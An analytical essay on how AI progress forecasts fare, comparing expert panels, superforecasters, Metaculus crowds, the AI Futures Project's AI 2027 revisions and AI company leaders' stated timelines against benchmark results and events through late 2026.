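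Carlini could tell that readers were overconfident before the question resolved, because their narrow intervals covered different ranges. A reader who was very unsure could have answered "0 to 100%" and been certain to be right. Carlini found similar overconfidence on all the questions, both among people who expected very fast progress and among people who expected very little. His result shows that many people will be surprised, but not which group was biased.

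### The LEAP panel

Since June 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute has repeatedly surveyed the same people in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel includes 339 experts from AI research, economics, industry and policy (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The second survey, in August and September 2025, included 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public (LEAP, *Wave 2*, 2025).

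Most of the panel's questions are about later years, but results on several AI tests have already reached or passed the forecasts. The table also includes forecasts by Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025.

| Quantity | Median expert | Todd | Best result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, 2030 | 75% | 97% | 94%, September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 14% | 23% | 33% or 53% |
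| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 6 hours | 3.1 hours, May 2026 |

The median member of the public expected AI to score only 50% on FrontierMath by 2030. Todd expected 32% by the end of 2026, and AI passed that a year early. These comparisons are inexact because Epoch AI corrected errors in 42% of the FrontierMath problems in June 2026, but the corrections are unlikely to explain such large differences.

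LiveCodeBench Pro tests difficult programming. The median expert expected the best score to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025. Todd gives 53% for the end of 2025. A reader of the institute's article pointed out that the relevant set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five were solved and 53% would mean eight. When companies test many models on so few problems, luck can easily raise the best score. The forecasts were still too low, because they were about the best measured score, but the size of the error overstates how far AI's programming ability exceeded expectations.

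Forecasters also misjudged the share of work in which people use AI. According to Todd, most expected 4% by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. The panel's organisers had shown respondents a starting value of 2%, based on an early version of a research paper, and later revised that value to 4.1%. If all these figures describe the same quantity, forecasters expected use to double and it grew by only about 40%, so they overestimated growth even though their forecast was too low.

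As with dates, scoring forecasts early can reveal only one kind of error. A forecast for 2030 can prove too low as early as 2026, but it can't prove too high until 2030. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the combined revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may well be too high, but a list of failed forecasts compiled in October could not include it.

Sometimes people disagree about the outcome. In its fifth survey, LEAP asked when AI would forecast as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute runs. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the best systems are now statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, although superforecasters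 are more accurate in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the dispute.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a comparison of AI forecasts with current human forecasts on the rival platform Metaculus. Ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a negligible difference (p = 0.935), down from about 20 points a year earlier. This makes near-parity more credible, at least on questions that resolve within months.

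The answer on mathematics is also provisional. LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, and 20% by 2030. Some gave low numbers because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and an award, so they may have been forecasting the length of the prize process rather than what AI can do. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is correct and publication is enough to resolve the question, then an event the experts gave a 10% chance has happened, which by itself is weak evidence of bias.

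### Do the errors shrink?

If forecasters are learning, their errors should shrink from one round to the next. Steinhardt's contest fits this pattern, since his own forecasts were well calibrated a year after the big surprise on MATH. But he is only one forecaster, and he chose to enter the second round because the first had gone badly.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament fits the learning explanation less well. Most of it took place after AI scored 50.3% on MATH in June 2022, so participants could have taken that surprising result into account. They still gave low probabilities to the progress that followed on MATH and MMLU. However, many were not AI specialists and may not have heard about the earlier result.

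Forecasters in the AI Digest survey reacted quickly to news. Before OpenAI announced o3, their median forecast for FrontierMath was about 30% below the eventual result. After o3 raised the best score from 2% to about 25%, the median was about 10% too high. The smaller second error is consistent with learning. Part of the overshoot came from the data rather than from overreaction, since OpenAI had measured o3's score itself and Epoch AI's own test of the model gave about 19%.

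LEAP's median expert seems to have learned more slowly. When the panel forecast METR's time horizon for 80% success in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute gave a starting value of 1.5 hours. The median forecast of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, about 8.4 months later, implies a doubling every 7.1 months. This is almost exactly METR's older trend, although several estimates by then put the doubling time since 2024 at around four months. Todd's six hours implies a doubling every 4.2 months.

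METR published a value of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. It had tested the model in March, so the published starting value was already out of date. The respondents could not have known this, so the miss was partly due to a delay in publication.

The experts' median forecasts also implied that progress on this measure would slow sharply. Their median date for a horizon of eight hours was 2030. Going from 3.4 hours at the end of 2026 to eight hours at the end of 2030 would require a doubling only every 39 months. Each figure is a median over many people, so possibly no single expert believed both.

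Superforecasters have changed their forecasts more than experts have. In the 2022 tournament, they gave much lower probabilities than experts to the AI progress that later occurred. By spring 2026, their median date for the eight-hour horizon was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public.

LEAP has repeated one question with the same people, about how large AI's effect on society will be by 2040. They answer on a ten-level scale that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Over nine months, the average expected level rose from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.18 to 7.25 among the public. Superforecasters moved most, as expected if their earlier AI forecasts had been the worst and they were learning from them. Among individual participants, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one.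 Sarma and colleagues hope to use such repeated questions to find out which experts respond best to new evidence, but this one won't resolve until 2040.

Todd's record shows the clearest improvement. His forecast of 32% on FrontierMath for the end of 2026 is too low by at least 3.5 in log-odds. His later forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro is too low by 1.3 on the same scale if the result was 53%, and his forecast of METR's horizon seems to be on track. This supports his claim that he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025. But the three forecasts are of different quantities, and he chose which of his forecasts to discuss.

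AI Digest has repeated its survey for 2026, with similar questions and a similar one-year horizon. If many of the same people answered, their results at the end of the year will therefore be a better test than any of these comparisons.

### Low test forecasts and AGI in 2050

LEAP's experts gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, even though AI had already reached some milestones years before they forecast. The date depends on a demanding definition of AGI, which requires a commercial AI system to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the occupation's useful non-physical tasks, and to cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

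The figure of 2050 also assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considers 80% likely. If we treat the panel's medians as one person's beliefs, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%. The overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional probability is 62.5%, since 0.8 × 62.5% = 50%. That is halfway between the experts' conditional probabilities of 50% for 2050 and 75% for 2065, so the overall median is around 2057.

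Underestimating test scores is compatible with expecting AGI in 2050. Epoch AI points out that people can expect AGI late because they think either that test scores will rise slowly or that high scores mean little for AGI. In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 forecast higher test scores than those who expected them later, but the two groups were about equally accurate. In the 2022 tournament, accuracy on resolved questions was also unrelated to beliefs about long-term risks.

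How much the misses should change a forecaster's AGI date depends on why she chose it. A forecaster in 2026 might expect AGI in 24 years, then learn that test scores are rising twice as fast as she thought. If she believed the whole wait depended on how fast scores rose, she should halve it and forecast 2038. If she expected AI to master the tests in six years and other obstacles to take a further 18, she should cut only the six years to three and forecast 2047.

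The experts seem closer to the second view, since they expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks by 2030 but didn't expect AGI until 2050. On that view, a run of low forecasts on tests is a reason to revise the AGI date slightly. Keeping 2050 after these misses would be hard to justify for someone who had reached that date by extrapolating test scores.

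## Forecasts revised in public: Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

Nobody can score a forecast for 2040 yet, but if its source keeps revising it, critics can study the direction and size of each revision, and the stated reasons for some. The reasons matter because two forecasters may both move their dates a year earlier, one after a surprisingly good test result and the other after choosing an easier definition of the event. Revisions to the median of Metaculus's crowd come without reasons, while the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, usually gives several for its own.

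### A Metaculus date that moved later

On 31 August 2025, the Metaculus community's median date for "weakly general AI" was 19 April 2027. On 26 July 2026, it was 23 August 2028. The median had moved back 492 days over a period of 329 days, so the expected wait had grown from about 20 months to 25. This went against the platform's longer trend towards shorter waits for AGI. In July 2026, the median for Metaculus's more demanding question, on the "first general AI system", was October 2032.

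A rational forecaster could have moved this far with no news except that the event had not happened. The date moved about 1.5 days later per day, which matches the earlier hazard formula with α of about 1.7. To match the starting wait as well, β must be about 3.3 years. In August 2025 this forecaster would have given a 34% chance that weakly general AI would arrive before 26 July 2026, so its failure to arrive was evidence that justified moving her date 16 months later.

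The calculation depends on when she thinks the waiting began. A β of 3.3 years means she reasons as if it began around May 2022, six months before ChatGPT. If she counted from the field's start in 1956 and gave the same date in August 2025, she would be much more certain of the hazard rate, and her date would move only 1.02 days later with each day that passed.

Other crowd forecasts suggest that a fast slide is normal. AI Digest's *Timeline of AI forecasts* (2026) collects forecasts from Metaculus and Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. In June 2026, the timeline listed the chance of AGI before each of several years. An uncertain-hazard forecaster with α = 1 and β = 3.8 years would give almost the same probabilities.

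| AGI before the start of | Crowd forecasts, June 2026 | Uncertain-hazard formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 27% | 29% |
| 2030 | 49% | 48% |
| 2031 | 57% | 54% |
| 2035 | 68% | 69% |
| 2040 | 77% | 78% |
| 2046 | 84% | 84% |

Someone who held these beliefs and learned only that AGI had not arrived would move her median later by two years each year. These questions differ from the one about weakly general AI, and AI Digest doesn't separate the two platforms, so we can't tell from the match what Metaculus's forecasters were thinking. But the match does make a shift of 1.5 days per day look unremarkable.

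But between the two dates, the forecaster also saw METR's best measured time horizon rise from 214 minutes to at least 16 hours. If she had counted just one result from those months as a milestone on the way to weakly general AI, her forecast in July 2026 would have been October 2027. With three milestones, it would have been March 2027, slightly earlier than her first forecast. To end up at August 2028, she must have treated a year of fast progress as almost irrelevant to the question.

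### Slow forecasters or an odd question?

Slow updating is a poor explanation for the slide to later dates. A crowd that was slow to take in good benchmark results would still have moved its date earlier, but by too little. It could have moved the date later only if it was still catching up with older disappointments.

Scott Alexander noticed that a Metaculus forecast about a wartime occupation fell almost every day, and wondered whether old predictions were holding back the average. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* tests this idea on about 1,000 yes-or-no questions by checking whether a change on one day predicts the change on the next. Across all the questions, a rise tended to be followed by a fall, probably because forecasts on little-used questions are noisy. On the questions with the most predictions, changes tended slightly to continue in the same direction the next day, with a correlation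 of very roughly 0.1, but this effect had disappeared by the second day.

If a one-point rise leads on average to another tenth of a point the next day, the crowd takes in about nine-tenths of the news immediately, and the delay is far too short to matter over eleven months. But the test would probably miss news being absorbed over several months, because each day's share would be tiny compared with the daily noise. The test also covered yes-or-no questions, not forecasts of dates.

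The resolution criteria are a more plausible explanation. The question requires a single system to pass a Turing test of the type once held for the Loebner Prize, solve puzzles about ambiguous pronouns, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (a US college entrance exam), and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system must have fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data and learn the game in less than 100 hours of play. Developers train their models on enormous amounts of text and have little commercial reason to build a system that meets these conditions. Forecasters may therefore have concluded that AI is improving quickly but that nobody will soon run this combination of tests, which would be a sensible reason to move the date later while benchmark scores rise.

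About 1,800 people have answered the question, and the community median can also shift when new people join or when only some earlier forecasters return. Two values of the median aren't enough to distinguish this from people changing their minds. The series is not reliable evidence of whether experts have become more pessimistic about AI.

### The most likely year and the median

The AI Futures Project's revisions are easier to interpret because named people make them and explain why. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, published the scenario *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021 and later worked at OpenAI. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander praised the earlier scenario's accuracy and listed a few misses. Kokotajlo had expected the US to restrict chip exports in mid-2024 and AI to beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. Alexander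 helped write *AI 2027*, so he isn't a neutral judge.

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, AI systems become good enough at coding in 2027 to speed up AI research greatly, and superintelligence follows by early 2028. Eli Lifland, one of its authors, said on the AI-risk podcast AXRP (*Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, 2026) that the scenario's timeline was close to Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, although 2027 was still his most likely year. Lifland's own median for a "superhuman coder" was 2030.

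The later revisions refer to two milestones. An Automated Coder (AC) exists once the leading AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) exists once a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

| Date of forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
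|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superhuman coder, or the scenario's timeline generally | 2028 | 2030 |
| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| August 2026 | SAR | End of 2028 | About 2030 |
| November 2026 | SAR | 2027 | 2027 |

The press reported the move between the first two rows as a long delay. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, says the group published a new model in December 2025 with headline dates of May 2031 for AC and July 2034 for superintelligence. *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, an article by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 that followed the Guardian, contrasted the early 2030s with 2027. Kokotajlo answered that the group's timelines had already been longer than 2027 at publication and were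 now a little longer still.

He had a point. The 2027 date was a most likely year and the 2031 date was a median, and they reflected different people's views, since the model's website used Lifland's settings by default. Kokotajlo's own median had moved by a year or two. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained that the group switched the default to Kokotajlo's settings to reduce the confusion. The switch made the headline date earlier without anyone changing their mind. Comparing 2027 with 2031 also slightly understates the real delay, because a superhuman coder is a somewhat higher bar than an AC.

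### A critique and a slower model

In 2025, before the group replaced its first model, a pseudonymous critic called titotal argued that the model had very little empirical support, especially for its assumption that METR's time horizon might grow faster than exponentially. Lifland had put the chance of such growth at 45%.

An invented example shows how much a forecast depends on whether doublings speed up. Suppose AI can do tasks that take a person one hour, and AC requires tasks of one working year, or about 2,000 hours, which is 11 doublings away. If each doubling takes four months, AC is 44 months away. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, AC is 27 months away, and the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months whatever its starting value. The two curves are hard to distinguish early on from a few years of noisy measurements, so the forecast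 depends heavily on the forecaster's judgement about the curve.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, accepted that a graph they had promoted did not represent the model's typical path to superhuman coders in March 2027, that one argument for faster-than-exponential growth was wrong, and that their forecasts for one benchmark were inconsistent with the rest of the model. They paid titotal $500. They still defended adjusting a model by judgement where data are missing, and thought theirs was the least bad timelines model available. Lifland first said the critique would not move their overall median much, but later added that the resulting changes plausibly would.

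The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model put full coding automation about three years later than its old one, mainly because the group now expected AI to speed up AI research less before coding was fully automated. The revision came mostly from changes to the model, and no single new measurement required it.

### Earlier again in 2026

Three months later the dates moved back. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, gave four main reasons:

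- They switched to version 1.1 of METR's time-horizon measurements.
- They added results for new models, including Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) and 4.5 (Lifland).
- Kokotajlo lowered the horizon that he thought AC required, at 80% success, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

The first three are new data or new interpretations of data. The fourth lowers a requirement in the model from three years to one without changing the definition of AC. By a rough calculation, starting from an 80% horizon of 1.5 hours, the three-year requirement is 12 doublings away, or 66 months at the old doubling time. The one-year requirement is about 42 months away at the new doubling time. The lower requirement accounts for 6 to 9 of the 24 months saved, depending on which change is applied first. The group's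 model is more complicated and gave a smaller total reduction, but the lower requirement's share may be similar. Lifland's date moved at least as far without this change, so the new data alone could evidently produce a revision of that size.

In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two ways of predicting AC, from AI company revenue and from "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially:

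months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift at AC − 1) / (uplift now − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 at AC. This gives 5 × log₂(19/1) ≈ 21 months, or May 2028.

The forecast's inputs are uncertain. In surveys of Anthropic's employees, uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. A METR study found only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Replacing Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 for present uplift with 1.2 makes the forecast for AC a year later, May 2029. Using a doubling time of 3.5 months, which the group derived from the employee surveys, moves it to November 2027.

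Kokotajlo found it striking that the methods based on revenue, uplift and time horizons all gave him about the same date, and he became somewhat more confident. This agreement is weaker support than three independent studies would be, because he chose the inputs for all three methods and the methods share much of the same model. The authors admit that they may have unconsciously chosen values that confirmed their views, though they tried not to look at the results first. Lifland did look at the simple uplift model's results before setting his own uplift values.

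The August revision also contained changes that should have made the dates later. The group had assumed that current progress was about as fast as it would be without AI's help. This made the forecasts too early as AI began to help more, so the group corrected it. The group also made clear that its dates assume development goes as fast as technically possible. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the earlier documentation had implied an allowance for deliberate slowdowns, while some authors had assumed none. Part of any difference between the old and new dates may therefore come from the change in this assumption. An AC that comes late because a government paused development would not count against the new forecasts.

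### Was reality slower than the scenario?

The group also grades *AI 2027* by comparing the pace of real events with the scenario's. If the world takes 16 months to reach the point the scenario reached in 12, the pace is 75%. The group estimated the pace at about 65% in April 2026 and at roughly 70–90% in August, with 75% as a working figure. Kokotajlo used the pace as another way to forecast AC, which would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%.

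By August 2026, progress was behind the authors' most likely scenario but ahead of the pace implied by both Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, so the 75% figure is not evidence that they were too optimistic. The scenario's superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, 23 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median of 2028, taken as the middle of that year, implied a wait of about 38 months, or about 60% of the scenario's pace. Lifland's median of 2030 implied about 37%. This could still change, because the scenario speeds up sharply in 2027 and steady progress would fall further behind it.

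The grade depends heavily on which quantities it includes. The blog Second Thoughts objected that the 65% came mainly from quantities such as benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The authors themselves estimated that AI's uplift to research was only 17% of what they had predicted, although company revenue was at 80%. Uplift drives the scenario, so a low value there matters more than a good result on data centres. Part of the shortfall arose because the authors had since lowered their estimate of the uplift at the scenario's start.

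The August grade is also not directly comparable with the earlier one, because the group dropped old predictions about mid-2025 benchmarks and late-2025 computing power, and began to estimate uplift inside companies separately from uplift for the public. They judged their prediction of public concern about AI to be their largest numerical error. They thought that "Coding Automation" had described early 2026 well, but that, contrary to the scenario, the Chinese government had not consolidated the country's AI projects by the middle of the year.

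### The November revision

On 10 November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all said in a new update that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. The largest reason for the change was METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had sped up. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, and the group used this to reach its figure of 1.7 for AI's own contribution. That figure put uplift five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the group had found uplift much further behind the scenario than most other measures. Either AI's contribution grew extraordinarily fast in three months or at least one of the estimates is badly wrong.

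To revise their forecasts, the authors kept only the simulated futures in their model that matched the 1.7 figure. This simple form of Bayes' rule gave a median of February 2027 for SAR. The median moved later when they also required the simulations to show a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028.

The filter treats 1.7 as a known fact, although METR gave a wide range for the overall acceleration. In Kokotajlo's August model, a speed-up of at least 1.7 had less than a 4% chance, so the odds against it were more than 24 to 1. Someone who started with those odds should think the speed-up more likely than not only if METR's report was more than 24 times as likely with a real speed-up as without one.

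Outsiders can't easily judge whether it was. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes how METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and saw test scores for three unreleased models. They ruled out extra computing power as the cause. But Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind the 80% figure, and METR accepts that readers must rely heavily on its judgement. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics also doubt METR's independence, because it needs Anthropic's cooperation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

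Other data pointed towards slower progress. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that tests overstate what AI can do in practice because they favour tasks with clear right answers. The length of real tasks that AI could complete inside OpenAI with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's trend implied. This finding concerns a different company and quantity from METR's estimate, so it doesn't directly contradict it, but it gives a forecaster a reason to revise by less than the filtered model.

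The newsletter writer thezvi criticizes the authors from the other side, arguing that they updated too late. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he says that anyone who made a major update after METR's report had already made a mistake. Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 about six weeks earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he adds that forecasters should have made many of these updates months before. He still puts the chance of SAR in 2027 at somewhat under 50%.

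A large revision alone doesn't prove an earlier mistake, since a well-calibrated forecaster will occasionally see an event happen that she gave a 4% chance. The argument about what Anthropic had already published is better, but that estimate came out after the August forecast, and the group published no full update between August and November. The group may have changed its forecast in September and not said so until November. Revisions published every few months combine many pieces of news, and the one credited with a change may not have caused most of it.

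### What so few revisions can show

The reasons sort roughly as follows.

| Revision | New data | Changed model | Changed threshold or condition | Corrected mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to January 2026, later | Slower progress than in the scenario | Smaller early speed-up from AI | Superhuman coder replaced by AC | Errors that titotal found |
| January to April 2026, earlier | New METR results | Faster doubling time | Kokotajlo's requirement cut from three years to one | None among the main reasons |
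| April to August 2026, slightly earlier | Uplift surveys, revenue | Two new methods | No deliberate slowdown | Progress without AI's help estimated wrongly |
| August to November 2026, earlier | METR's report on Anthropic | Simulations filtered to match it | None for SAR | Cause of the model's error still unclear |

Some entries are better evidence of learning than others. A reader can check whether new METR results were better than the forecasting model had implied, but it is much harder to check whether a forecaster should have lowered a threshold because an AI model impressed her. If she lowers the threshold at the same time as she updates on better results, she may be counting the same news twice.

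The series is also too short for the tests that economists use. Including his move from 2027 to 2028 before publication, Kokotajlo's main revisions went later twice and then earlier three times. These five moves could have come in ten orders, two of which group all the moves in each direction together, so such a grouping would arise by chance 20% of the time. Adding Lifland's revisions helps very little because the two men share a model and read the same reports.

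Published distributions allow a better test. In August, Kokotajlo gave AC a 10% chance of arriving by January 2027, 50% by November 2027 and 90% by April 2030. A skewed curve fitted to these dates has a standard deviation of about 1.9 years, so if he updates as a Bayesian would, the squares of his later revisions to the mean should add up to about 3.6 on average. His median for SAR then moved by about a year and a half, which squares to 2.3. SAR is harder to predict than AC, so its expected total should be larger than 3.6. His revision was therefore large but consistent with Bayesian updating.

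Lifland's August forecast can hardly fail this test because its distribution is so wide. He gave AC a 10% chance of arriving after October 2070, so moving the date by three years uses almost none of the movement the test allows. A reader once asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty. The project replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that uncertainty could grow if AC seemed further away. This is correct for a Bayesian, so a single widening forecast doesn't prove that the forecaster made a mistake.

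Kokotajlo and his co-authors used the subtitle of their April update to remind readers that they had promised to update in both directions. Their record counts against the suspicion that they always keep the date the same distance away, or that they only ever move it closer. It is weaker evidence that they were learning well, because a forecaster who overreacts to each new result also moves in both directions. Kokotajlo went from 2028 to late 2029 and back to mid-2028 within about a year. A reversal like this moves the forecast without bringing him any closer to an answer. Many of them would suggest overreaction, but real changes in the evidence could easily explain one.

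If METR's estimate is right, the December model changed the most important point in the wrong direction by lowering the speed-up expected from AI before full automation. The change may still have been reasonable in 2025. Judging that would require knowing what evidence about the speed-up was available then and how the authors weighed it.

Their newest forecasts will be easier to score. In November, the authors gave chances between 35% and 65% that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to outperform top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks would arrive before 2028. The outcome will be known within 14 months, unless such a slowdown happens first.

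## Timelines stated by AI developers

The leaders of AI companies know how fast work is going inside them, while outside groups like the AI Futures Project have to guess. Company leaders also often see a new model's results months before the public does. But their predictions also help them raise money, hire staff and negotiate with governments. A short timeline from one of them may reflect better information, a commercial interest or both.

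### What they predicted

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, Sam Altman runs OpenAI and Elon Musk founded xAI. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded Google DeepMind, which Hassabis leads. Amodei gave his 2023 forecast on the Dwarkesh Podcast and his forecast about code in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). His statements at two meetings in Davos appear in Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* and Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). For the others, the table uses quotations collected by jessicata, who reviews AI predictions on LessWrong every year.

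| Who and when | Prediction | Target date | Outcome by November 2026 | Date error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, August 2023 | AI could seem like a well-educated person in an hour's conversation | August 2025 to August 2026 | Probably happened, but no agreed test | About 0 |
| Musk, late 2024 | AI "probably" smarter than any single human | End of 2025 | Did not happen | At least +10 months |
| Amodei, January 2025 | AI better than almost all humans at almost all things | 2026 or 2027 | Open | – |
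| Altman, early 2025 | AGI "probably" during this US presidential term | January 2029 | Open | – |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | AI that invents scientific theories | 2028 to 2030 | Open | – |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Depends on whose code counts | About 0 to +8 months at Anthropic, more elsewhere |
| Musk, 2025 | AI smarter than any human at anything | 2025, or 2026 "for sure" | Open until the end of 2026 | – |
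| Legg, 2025 | 50% chance of AGI | 2028 | Open | – |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI says it succeeded | About 0 |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | An automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Open | – |
| Amodei, January 2026 | AI does most software engineering from start to finish | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open | – |

Only four of the eleven deadlines have passed, and Musk's prediction for 2025 is the one clear miss. Even that prediction was just "mostly false" according to jessicata, because AI's uneven abilities make it hard to judge.

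When Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him about human-level AI in 2023, Amodei said that the answer depended on the threshold, and he chose conversation. He said only that this "could happen", so the forecast would have been hard to prove wrong. Patel later thought it had been basically accurate, although critics sometimes describe it as a failed prediction of human-level AI.

In another interview with Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026, Amodei said the technology had progressed about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two". That margin is wide for a forecast of two to three years, since an event forecast for two years away could take four and still fall within it.

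Dario Amodei has given the same date with very different levels of confidence. In January 2025, he said that "we will have" systems better than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027. In a February statement, he called a similar level of ability possible by then and almost certain by 2030. In March, Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. If the date passes without such a system, his Brier score would be 0.81 if he had meant a 90% chance, but only 0.06 if he had meant 25%.

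### Whose code counts

On 10 March 2025, Amodei said he thought AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months, but he didn't say whose code he meant. He said it might be writing essentially all of the code in twelve months.

That autumn, after the deadline, Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" at Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether AI was writing 90% of all the code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was on many teams, but not uniformly. *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, found even this too generous, estimating that AI wrote about half of the lines merged into Anthropic's shared code and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%.

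Fortune (2026) and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* give later figures and some for other programmers.

| Code counted | Share written by AI | Date of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Lines merged at Anthropic | About 50% | Autumn 2025 |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts for a single use | Probably closer to 90% than 50% | Autumn 2025 |
| Code across Anthropic, according to a spokesperson | 70–90% | January 2026 |
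| Lines merged at Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 |
| Code at Microsoft | About 30% | April 2025 |
| US programmers' Python functions on the website GitHub | About 29% | Study published in January 2026 |

If Amodei meant all professional programming, he was far too early. If he meant Anthropic's merged code, he was probably about eight months early, measured from the end of his six-month window. This estimate is imprecise because the May figure is a lower limit. Anthropic's system misses some of the lines Claude wrote, and the remaining lines include some that ordinary software generated automatically, so Claude may have reached 90% by May or earlier. If single-use scripts count too, Amodei was roughly on time.

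Redwood Research predicted in autumn 2025 that the 90% mark would take 9 to 15 months from March instead of three to six, which fits the Anthropic result. It treated Amodei's statement as a 65% chance of success within six months. A sceptic who had given failure an 80% chance would have assigned about 2.3 times as much probability (80/35) to what happened, so one such miss should only about double a reader's odds that the sceptic is the better forecaster.

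Even a correct forecast of the share of code written by AI would not have shown how much work AI saves. If a programmer writes 100 lines a day as before and AI adds 900 lines of little value, AI has written 90% of the code without saving her any work. A milder version of this has happened at Anthropic, where the typical engineer merged eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of those lines, the other 20% still came to 1.6 times the engineer's entire output in 2024. Anthropic accepts that the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

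Redwood Research was less concerned about Amodei's forecast than about his claim that it had come true. Fundraising can tempt a company leader to predict fast progress and later to report that the prediction was right. Readers who rely on the same person to report the outcome will then underestimate the error. Written reports seem more reliable than interviews here. In a written document, Anthropic gives a lower number than its leaders had given in public and explains that their figure included scripts and experimental code.

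### A research intern by OpenAI's own measure

Altman announced OpenAI's two research goals in a livestream on 28 October 2025 (Bellan, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a ‘legitimate AI researcher’ by 2028*). In *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of building a research intern "according to our measurements". It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

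OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge how often its agents completed the tasks that researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone had to intervene at least once.

This doesn't contradict the company's claim, because its definition allows human direction, and human interns need help too. But the definition doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may receive. The four-to-eight-hour tasks are also much shorter than "a few days", and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex. If the definition required the system to finish most tasks of a few days without intervention, the goal would probably still be unmet and the date error would be positive.

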